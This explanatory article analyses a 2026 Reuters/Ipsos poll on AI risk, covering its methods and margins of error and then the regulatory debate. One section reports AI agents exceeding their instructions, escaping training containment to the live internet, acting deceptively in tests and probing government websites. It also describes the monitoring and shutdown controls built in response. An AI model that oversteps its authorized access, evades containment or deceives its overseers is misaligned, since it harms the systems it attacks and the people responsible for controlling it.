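# The October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI risk: what US voters said about Trump, Congress and regulation

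## What the poll asked, who answered and what they said

The polling company Ipsos surveyed Americans nationwide for the news agency Reuters about artificial intelligence (AI) and the federal government's handling of it. The poll ran for six days, ending on Monday, 5 October 2026, and Reuters published the results on 7 October, four weeks before the midterm congressional elections of 3 November. Among respondents who said they were registered to vote, 57% said President Donald Trump's administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or was not taking them seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI.

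Ipsos, a French company founded in 1975, polls for Reuters throughout the year. In June 2026 it asked about topics including Trump's job approval, the strikes on Iran, mining the moon, a night of cage fighting on the White House lawn, and the data centers that AI runs on. It had already asked about AI in August 2025, when 71% of respondents feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to a Reuters story in the newspaper BusinessWorld. In September 2026, nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, as reported in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

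The timing of the October poll matters a little because people were asked whether Washington took AI seriously while the president was making news on that subject. Interviewing lasted six days and ended on a Monday, so it began on Wednesday, 30 September, the day after Trump met AI executives at the White House. That same week he announced that several leading developers had accepted voluntary safety principles.

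### The results

Every published figure comes from a single Reuters story of 7 October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes its opening sentence, in which most voters "want the government to write new regulations for the technology". International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) gives the numbers on the administration, Congress, threats to workers and stricter regulation. The fullest account is a Chinese-language article from a Taiwanese news outlet, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), which gives the same numbers and adds those on loss of control, data centers and military targets. International Business Times and 商傳媒 both worked from Reuters, so their matching numbers make a copying error unlikely but don't otherwise confirm the figures.

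For its Reuters polls, Ipsos normally publishes a topline, a document with the exact question wording, the results and the survey method. Searches turned up neither the October topline nor a full copy of the Reuters story. The question wording, answer options, sample size and margin of error are therefore unconfirmed, as are the party splits missing from the table below.

| Registered voters who… | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
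|---|---|---|---|---|
| say the Trump administration does not take AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 57% | – | – | about a third |
| say the same of Congress | 54% | – | – | – |
| see AI as a threat to American workers | 84% | – | – | – |
| see competition from foreign workers as a threat to them | 74% | – | – | – |
| see large corporations as a threat to them | 73% | – | – | – |
| see illegal immigration as a threat to them | 60% | – | – | – |
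| worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% | – | – | – |
| support stricter government regulation of AI | a majority | 80% | – | 61% |
| support limits on data center construction | 56% | 69% | 55% | 43% |
| oppose the government using AI to choose military targets | 57% | – | – | – |

Although 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, they did not necessarily think it was the worst threat workers face or expect to lose their own jobs. Voters could call more than one of the four a threat, and the shares add up to 291%, so the average voter saw a threat in nearly three of them. In June, Reuters and Ipsos had found that 53% of adults worried about AI putting them or someone in their household out of work.

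Some 62% of respondents were worried about loss of control, the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The item as reported joins two ideas, AI getting out of control and AI endangering humanity's future, and a respondent might well believe the first without believing the second. The only published version of this result is a Chinese paraphrase of an English question, so any English version is a translation back and its exact wording is unreliable.

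On military targets, 商傳媒 reports that opposition rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57%. An 8-point change is too large to be due to chance, even if each poll had only 1,000 respondents (the margin of error on the difference would then be about 4.4 points). But it reflects a change of opinion only if Ipsos asked the same question of the same kind of respondent both times. Comparing all adults in one year with registered voters in the next would mix a change of opinion with a change of population.

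### Filling in the missing party numbers

A rough breakdown of registered voters by party is enough to narrow some of the gaps in the table. The topline for the June poll (Ipsos, 2026) lists 1,338 Democrats, of whom 83% said they were registered at their current address, 1,463 Republicans (87%) and 1,730 independents and others (61%). That makes about 1,110, 1,270 and 1,060 registered people, or 32%, 37% and 31% of the total. These shares are rough because the percentages are weighted and the head counts are not. All the October numbers are known for the data center question, so it can be used to check the shares. Combining the party figures of 69%, 43% and 55% in those proportions gives 55%, which is close enough to the reported 56% for rough estimates.

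If a third of Republicans fault the administration, they supply about 12 of the 57 percentage points, so roughly one critic in five is a Republican. The other 45 points must come from Democrats and independents, which requires about 70% of those two groups combined to fault the administration. How the 70% splits between them is unknown. It could be 90% of Democrats and 50% of independents, or the gap could be much narrower.

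The same method gives an estimate of the missing overall figure for stricter regulation. If independents fell between the Republicans' 61% and the Democrats' 80%, as they fell between the parties on data centers, the total would be between 67% and 73%. Independents could fall outside the parties' range, but the overall majority would disappear only if they rejected regulation almost unanimously.

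The partisan pattern on regulation differs from the one on the administration's handling of AI risk. Most Republicans (61%) want stricter rules, but only about a third think the administration is too relaxed about the risks. At least 28% of Republicans must therefore want stricter rules without thinking the administration is too relaxed, even if every Republican who does think so also wants stricter rules.

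### Who answered

The June topline is the best available guide to how Ipsos works for Reuters, though it doesn't prove what Ipsos did in October. Ipsos interviewed 4,531 adults between 3 and 8 June through KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who answer surveys from time to time. The panel is "probability-based", which means that Ipsos recruits its members at random. Many cheaper online polls rely on volunteers who sign themselves up. This matters in a poll about technology, because people who seek out online surveys may well be more comfortable with computers than their neighbors are, and no formula can be used to work out by how much. Random recruitment also means that the pollster knows each person's chance of selection, which is needed to calculate the sampling error.

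Even with random recruitment, some people decline to join the panel and some members ignore invitations. Ipsos also conducted the June poll only in English, which excluded voters who could not comfortably answer in that language.

Weighting deals with part of this. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the adult population but only 16% of the people who answered. Ipsos would then count each of its members as 1.25 people (20 divided by 16) and everyone else as slightly less than one. In practice, the weights have to meet many such targets at once. For June, Ipsos adjusted for gender by age, race and ethnicity, region, urban or rural residence, education, household income, party identification and 2024 vote. The demographic targets came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. The party targets came from a yearly reference survey, adjusted for people who had since changed their party allegiance.

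Two items on that list address the suspicion that the October poll, whose headline was critical of Trump, included too many of his opponents. Ipsos weights the sample so that Trump voters, Harris voters and people who did not vote in 2024 each have their correct share, and does the same for party identification. If it followed the same practice in October, a simple surplus of Democrats cannot explain the 57%. The sample could still be skewed if, for example, the Trump voters who answer surveys are less loyal to him than those who don't. Weighting cannot correct for that because Ipsos has no outside benchmark for loyalty.

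Ipsos identifies registered voters by asking people whether they are registered at their current address. In June, 75% of adults said they were, 21% said they were not and 4% were unsure. Limiting the results to registered voters excludes a quarter of adults, including a larger share of independents than of partisans.

Registered voters also differ from the people who actually vote, so pollsters try to identify likely voters. In a poll for The Washington Post and ABC News on 9–13 October, also on KnowledgePanel, Ipsos (2026) found that 63% of registered voters were absolutely certain to vote in November, 17% said they probably would and 2% had already voted. It then estimated the likely electorate by giving each registered voter a probability of voting. None of the published AI figures from the Reuters poll include this adjustment, so they describe a larger and less committed group than the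 one that decided the midterms.

### What "not seriously enough, or at all" adds together

Ipsos got the 57% and the 54% by adding the share of respondents who said the administration (or Congress) does not take AI risks seriously enough to the share who said it does not take them seriously at all. These are rather different opinions, since the first could come from someone who thinks the government is doing a decent job and should do a bit more. The published reports do not give the split, so the 57% could be made up of 50% "not seriously enough" and 7% "not at all", which would be a mild rebuke, or 20% and 37%, which would be a damning one.

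Ipsos does this routinely and marks the sums "Net" in its toplines. In June, for instance, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the increased use of AI, for a net of 73%. Some nets differ by a point from the sum of the printed figures, because Ipsos rounds every percentage to a whole number but calculates the net from the unrounded figures. On AI and jobs in one's own household, 27% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, with a net of 53%. Opposition to new data centers came to 21% and 24%, with a net of 44%. A one-point difference is harmless in most results, but it matters more when the result of interest is only 3 points wide, as the gap between the administration and Congress is.

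Without the October topline, we also can't tell how many respondents are satisfied with the administration. The 43% outside the 57% may include people who skipped the question or answered "don't know" or "not sure", options that Reuters/Ipsos questions often offer. When Ipsos asked in June which party had the better approach to the economy, a familiar political subject, 25% of adults said they did not know. The share could easily be that large for a question about the government's attitude to AI risk.

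A topline would also show how the questions were worded. Political Wire quotes Reuters as saying that voters want "new regulations", while International Business Times writes of "stricter" regulation. Voters who believe there are hardly any rules now would probably hear no difference, but those who think the existing rules need enforcing might say yes to one and no to the other. In the June poll, opposition to data centers was 44% when Ipsos asked about building them in the United States and 57% when it asked the same people about their own community. The October figure of 56% for "limits" on construction might therefore have been quite different if the question had been phrased another way.

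### The margin of error

A sample never matches the population exactly. The margin of error is the range, at 95% confidence, within which chance in sampling alone may move a result. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. The 1.96 is there because, in a normal distribution, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the center. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is at its largest.

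For the June poll of 4,531 adults, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 4,531 and taking the square root gives 0.0074, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.0146, or about 1.5 percentage points. The margin is much larger for small groups. Ipsos (2026) lists 324 Republicans in its topline for the August poll, and the same steps give 5.4 points.

| Group | People | Margin from the formula | Margin stated by Ipsos |
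|---|---|---|---|
| June, all adults | 4,531 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| June, registered voters | 3,578 | 1.64 | 1.7 |
| June, Republicans | 1,463 | 2.56 | 2.6 |
| August, all adults | 1,215 | 2.81 | 2.9 |
| August, registered voters | 951 | 3.18 | 3.3 |
| August, Republicans | 324 | 5.44 | 5.6 |

Ipsos's numbers are always a touch higher, because of the weighting. When some respondents count for more than one person and others for less, the sample behaves as though it were smaller than it is. Pollsters express the loss as a design effect, which for June was 1.05. The 4,531 interviews were worth about 4,315 unweighted ones, and every margin grows by the square root of 1.05, or 2.5%. Apply that to the 5.44 for August's Republicans and the result is 5.58, which rounds to the 5.6 that Ipsos states. (The exact design effect in August may have been slightly different.)

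The length of the interviewing period suggests which row applies to October. The June poll took six days, as did one that Ipsos (2026) ran for Reuters from 15 to 20 April with 4,557 adults. The August poll, with 1,215 adults, took four. A six-day poll in October would fit the larger design, with around 4,500 adults and 3,600 registered voters, and so a margin of about 1.7 points for the headline results, though this is an inference from two similar polls. Even if a full copy of the Reuters story were found, it might give only a rounded margin. The June Reuters story, carried in The Star as *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), gives a margin of 2 points for all adults, where Ipsos gives 1.5.

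The main findings hold whether the margin of error is 1.7 points or, as in August, 3.3. The 54% verdict on Congress has a range of 52.3% to 55.7% with the smaller margin and 50.7% to 57.3% with the larger, a majority in either case. The 57% for the administration is further above half. Among Republicans, the 61% support for stricter regulation stays above half even with a margin of 5.6 points. In a small poll, the 55% of independents who favor limits on data centers might not be a clear majority. A sample like August's would contain perhaps 330 registered independents, and the lower end of the range would fall just below 50%.

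All of this accounts only for chance. Ipsos warns in its October topline for the Post and ABC News that sampling error is not the only cause of differences between polls. A leading phrase in a question, an earlier question that makes people anxious, or the absence of a kind of voter who never answers surveys can each shift a result by more than 1.7 points, and a larger sample would not fix this. Because the exact wording and order of the questions are unknown, these are bigger uncertainties about the October results than chance.

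### Is the administration really judged more harshly than Congress?

The administration's 57% is 3 points higher than Congress's 54%. Checking whether the margins of error overlap is the wrong way to test whether this difference is noise, and here it could well give the wrong answer. With a margin of 1.7 points on either side, the ranges are 55.3–58.7% for the administration and 52.3–55.7% for Congress, which overlap slightly.

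The reason is that the same people answered both questions. Somebody who faults both the administration and Congress adds to both totals and leaves the gap where it was. So does somebody who faults neither. Only the people who fault one and spare the other can move it. A paired comparison looks at those people alone. If b is the share who fault only the administration and c the share who fault only Congress, the gap is b − c, and its margin of error is

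margin = 1.96 × √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Nobody has published b and c for the October poll, so the shares used here are illustrative. If 10% fault only the administration (b) and 7% fault only Congress (c), then 47% fault both and 36% fault neither, which matches the reported totals (47 + 10 = 57, and 47 + 7 = 54). The expression inside the square root, b + c − (b − c)², is then 0.17 − 0.0009 = 0.1691. The margin on the 3-point gap is 1.3 points with 4,000 respondents and 2.5 points with 1,000. The gap is larger than the margin in both cases, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

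If Ipsos had asked each question of a separate sample, the margin of error on the gap would have been 2.2 points with 4,000 people in each sample and 4.4 points with 1,000. With the smaller samples, the 3-point gap would have been within the margin of error. Asking the same people both questions makes smaller gaps detectable because most opinions about the two institutions cancel out in the comparison.

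How much they cancel depends on how many people judge the administration and Congress differently. If the illustration instead had 25% faulting only the administration and 22% faulting only Congress, the totals would still be 57% and 54%, but nearly half of voters would judge the two differently. The margins would then rise to 2.1 points with 4,000 respondents and 4.2 with 1,000. We can't tell from the reported totals which version is closer to the truth, only that at least 11% of voters fault both, because 57% and 54% add up to 111%.

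The published figures are rounded, so 57% could be anything from 56.5% to 57.5%, and 54% anything from 53.5% to 54.5%. The gap in the sample was therefore between 2 and 4 points, before allowing for chance. If the poll was as large as the ones in April and June, and if most voters judge the administration and Congress alike, the administration probably did slightly worse. Even the missing topline might not settle the matter, because in June Ipsos broke its results down by party but did not show how answers to one question related to answers to another. Checking that would require the individual responses.

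## The case that Washington underplays the risk

The 57% of registered voters who faulted the administration and the 54% who faulted Congress have some well-known people on their side. These people don't all argue in the same way, but put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI can do serious harm, and its developers have already lost control of it in small ways.
2. Nobody can rely on those developers to police themselves.
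3. The safety promises they have made to the government carry no penalty.
4. No federal law fills the gap.

If all four claims hold, a government that is content with the present arrangement is taking the risk too lightly.

### Who makes the case

商傳媒 names Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little but both want the federal government to act. Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has concentrated on jobs and on the power of the people who own AI companies. In October 2025 his committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, slowed its work in August 2026, he threatened action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist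 and still an ally on the far right, has focused more on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing it until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The most prominent warning from an AI researcher in September came from Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic and then quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon blamed the companies, so his warning supports the case against Washington only if the government is also at fault for letting them continue.

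Days later the companies' own leaders joined in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 12 September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI developers all backed a slower pace within nine hours.

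These executives want to keep building AI, but more slowly and with more checks, which falls far short of the ban in Bannon's letter. They differ over how much they need from Washington. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would make developers test their most advanced models and give the government "the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe". Altman said he would welcome federal safety standards but that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

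The executives also have an interest in the outcome. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for rules that would concentrate power in Anthropic and end open-source AI. Musk, who endorsed the essay, rents data center capacity to Anthropic. A rule that suits an incumbent can still be a good one, but a call for regulation from a company that expects to pass the tests is weaker evidence of danger than the same call from someone like Coxon, who gave up his job.

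Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that under Trump's policy "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote her in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, their story on another September poll.

### What happened between July and early October

The events behind the September warnings began in July, when an OpenAI test of its models' capabilities turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests that month. In early August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from both companies had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine cybersecurity test, and that some of their behavior looked deceptive. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*,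 an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) treats these incidents as the direct cause of OpenAI's first pause.

OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest models it was preparing for release. Some of the work had already restarted, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

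By 11 September, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei's essay followed the next day.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped containment during training. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task on its own, was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. The mechanism for stopping it also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted that training run and later extended the halt to all training and testing of its most capable models.

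The public learned of this second pause on the weekend of 26 September, along with separate incidents involving federal websites. During the summer, OpenAI agents gathering information from those sites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The outside evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that several other AI companies had disclosed cases of their models going rogue, some of which involved hacking websites.

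On Monday 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive in tests and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Ipsos began interviewing two days after OpenAI's announcement.

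Voters could have known about all of these events when Ipsos questioned them, but the published results don't include a question about how many did. 商傳媒, following Reuters, connects public anxiety to malfunctioning agents, break-ins at companies and researchers' warnings of extinction. That is a reasonable guess, but it comes from the reporting, not the poll. People may just as well have been thinking about their jobs or a nearby data center.

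### How serious is the harm?

The attack on Hugging Face is the critics' best evidence because the target was a real company. Altman called it the most severe event OpenAI had seen. The incidents on federal websites were much milder. The SEC said the agents accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no sign of an effect on its website or databases.

The incidents are alarming more for how they happened than for the damage they did. In each case a model did something its developers had not authorized, and some of those developers had built barriers to prevent it. The British institute's report carries particular weight because the institute doesn't sell AI models. Yicai reported that the institute had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear without specific prompting.

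These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, and critics rely on a forecast to argue that one could follow. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes Amodei's forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast deserves attention because he sees unreleased models that outsiders don't, but it remains one executive's estimate. The summer's incidents support the claim that developers' controls sometimes fail. They are much weaker evidence that AI might endanger humanity's future, which worried 62% of voters in the poll, because people noticed and stopped the problem in every case.

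### Can the companies police themselves?

Critics have two reasons to doubt that AI companies will hold back, and they usually start with money. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. According to press reports that Liu cites, OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the three months to June, up 18% on the previous quarter, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same period was over $11.5 billion. A company in OpenAI's position has strong reasons to release its next model quickly, and Berkowitz doubts that companies will hold back when they can't be sure their competitors will too.

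The other ground is competence, and the evidence for it is better because it comes from OpenAI's own incident report. In August the company said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment. A month later a model reached the live internet. In its safety argument for that training run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. "The incident exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions," the company wrote. OpenAI was trying to contain the model and failed, and nothing about the incident suggests bad faith. That failure is a better argument for outside inspection than suspicion about the company's motives.

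OpenAI published the report, which a company trying to hide its failures would not have done. But the claim about the attempted hack of the Department of Education website came from Transluce, and OpenAI had not confirmed it when the story broke. That somewhat supports the view that companies' own disclosures may not be enough.

### Promises without penalties, and no law behind them

Trump announced that leading developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, but the agreements specified no consequences for breaking them, 商傳媒 reports. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do likewise. This would let outsiders see much more than they can now, but the commitments have the same weakness, because either company could withdraw them. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has already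 gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone is worth doing.

Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with air travel. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, says that safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues training its most advanced models. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Federal agencies can refuse permission to operate in both of those industries, whereas OpenAI was writing guidelines for its own AI training.

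Congress had not given any agency that power over AI by the time of the poll. Laws against hacking and fraud still applied, but they are mostly enforced after someone has been harmed, and the critics want a check beforehand.

The lack of a law doesn't prove that Washington takes the risk lightly. An official could be very worried about AI and still believe that a law would do more harm than good, for instance by letting China catch up. This is why critics emphasize what Trump has said. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, and in the week that OpenAI announced its second pause, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But that same week he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, which suggests he takes them at least somewhat seriously.

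In response to the worry about China, Amodei thinks slowing AI progress from extremely fast to merely fast would leave the United States with most of its lead and could make AI much safer. He points to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. He thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself would be hardest. However, a training run is much easier to hide than a missile, which satellites can photograph.

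### Do the pauses show that companies can restrain themselves?

People who think Washington has the balance about right can point to OpenAI's conduct. The company stopped important work twice in three months and held back a new model, though no law required it to. It also put off its stock market listing for the year while it worked on safety, and accepted that its new monitoring would need about 20% more computing power on top of what the monitored work used. Those are real costs for a company losing $12.3 billion a quarter, and they count against the idea that AI companies never put safety ahead of profit.

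People commenting online in August suggested that OpenAI's first pause was marketing, or cover for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when demand for Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Outsiders can't tell whether a pause is for safety or convenience, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI paused for reasons other than the ones it gave.

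The timing is a better objection. OpenAI paused both times after a model had escaped, which is less reassuring than preventing the escapes. The pauses were also short, and some of the training that stopped in the summer restarted after two weeks. In September OpenAI at first stopped only the affected training run. It halted the rest of the work on its most capable models around 25 September and ended the pause on 1 October, the second day of Ipsos's interviews. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most 24 days after warning that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for hacking. The company may have added enough safeguards in between, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were enough. It also decided alone when to resume training after the second pause, having promised to do so "only when we are confident" in the new safeguards.

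The strongest objection is that one company's pause doesn't bind its competitors. If OpenAI stops and the others carry on, one of them may build the dangerous model instead, and OpenAI will have paused for nothing. Altman talked of a joint pause in September, which suggests he saw the problem.

Two OpenAI publications from November bear on this dispute, though both came out after the poll. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, supports the companies' side. It reports that OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI made these specific repairs to the September failures without a law requiring them.

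At the end of the month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time developers reached a limit, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The critics had made the same argument in September, and OpenAI was now making it too, even though its own pauses are the best evidence against them. Limits that companies agree among themselves would still be voluntary unless a government enforced them. Altman and Brockman also did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

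## The administration's case

The Trump administration has so far preferred to leave such limits voluntary, and it defends this first on economic grounds. In reply to the poll, 商傳媒 reports, a White House official said the administration's first priority was a thriving economy that gives workers more opportunities, and that it would try to reduce the effects of short-term disruption. The reply addresses the concern of the 84% of voters who see AI as a threat to American workers, but not that of the 62% who worry about loss of control.

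### Growth, China and the cost of rules

Trump said on 29 September 2026 that AI would produce "unbelievable growth", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Spending on data centers and computer equipment had already sped up the economy and pushed up share prices, though the gains in investment accounts went to higher-income Americans. The argument is weak as a reply to worried voters because a bookkeeper can lose her job while the economy grows quickly, and she may not own any shares.

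The argument from competition with China is older and more central to the administration's case. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared AI to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Much of the dispute is about which mistake would be harder to undo. If the plan is right, falling behind could be permanent, whereas Congress can always add a safety rule later. Critics reply that a country that falls behind can catch up, but it may not be able to regain control of an AI system that has escaped.

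Trump also thinks the United States is well ahead. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said on the day he met the executives (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A large lead rather weakens the argument against stifling AI, and it helps Amodei's case for a slower pace. The administration could reply that nobody knows how much a slowdown would cost, and that China has no duty to slow down as well.

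The strength of the China argument also depends on the rule. It is a good argument against a year's halt to training, which would plainly shrink the United States' lead. Requiring an outside audit, or a report within days of an accident, would reduce that lead far less, so the argument is fairly poor against such rules, and the administration has itself asked companies for both.

Officials complain that regulation would come too early and that it would differ from state to state. Vice President JD Vance made the first complaint in Paris in February 2025, when he told an international AI summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". House Speaker Mike Johnson supplied some evidence for it in September 2026, when he said that advances in technology had already made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Such rapid change is a problem for a law that spells out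 technical details, but much less of one for a law that only requires companies to report accidents. The second complaint is that if fifty states write fifty sets of rules, a large company can afford to follow them but a start-up may not be able to.

In September, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. This can be read as an argument for leaving AI risks to the president's discretion. A president can respond to a new danger within a day, while Congress may take years and then get the details wrong. But this approach works only if the president learns of the danger in time and has the legal power to act on it, and if later presidents are also strong and smart.

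### What the administration did before September 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI. That order had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and directed agencies to undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal.

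The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Most aimed to speed up AI development, for example through faster permits for data centers and fewer federal rules. The White House also asked for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, in case they were holding back AI. But officials also seem to have considered the dangers real. The plan acknowledged how little people understand about the inner workings of the most advanced models. It recommended research on how to interpret and control them, and federal testing for national security risks such as help with biological weapons.

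In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, after attempts at preemption in Congress had failed. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money.
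- White House advisers were to draft a national law to replace state rules, leaving alone certain subjects such as child safety.

The draft became the White House's national framework of March 2026, a set of recommendations to Congress. The White House asked lawmakers to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI while keeping protections for children. It also advised them not to create a new federal regulator for AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-developed standards. The framework had no legal force. Critics could fairly point out that the White House was trying to remove state rules before there were federal ones to replace them.

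By June 2026 the administration was paying more attention to the most capable models. An order described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) let companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give national security agencies early access to the systems that were best at hacking, which the agencies would have 30 days to examine. Participation was voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month.

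The White House completed another AI framework in the autumn, but its rules were not public when Reuters published the poll, according to International Business Times.

### The accord of 29 September

On the day of the meeting, Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot to help people navigate government services, and he had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local opposition, promising that the companies would benefit the places where they built.

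After lunch at the White House, Trump announced a written agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch but are not listed as signatories.

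The text, which Trump posted on Truth Social that night, contains four voluntary steps. The companies promised "robust internal controls", meaning procedures and technical barriers that keep a model within its limits. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that staff would monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and would have enough authority to stop it from hacking. An "independent external auditor" would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would then read the internal and external auditors' reports. The remaining step appears to be the internal review, since the companies later promised to form a team for it.

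The part about staff authority mattered because a safety team that could only raise concerns would not have helped at OpenAI. On the day of the meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored them.

### Who checks, and what follows a breach

Each company chooses its own auditor, as in financial auditing. But US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a public board inspects the firms that audit them. The accord has no equivalent. Its auditors also check whether a company's controls work, not whether its model is safe enough to release, so a company could pass by setting itself undemanding controls and following them.

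The reports then go to a committee of the company's directors. News accounts of the accord mention no duty to share them with the government or the public, so the company, which pays for the reports, could keep a critical one private.

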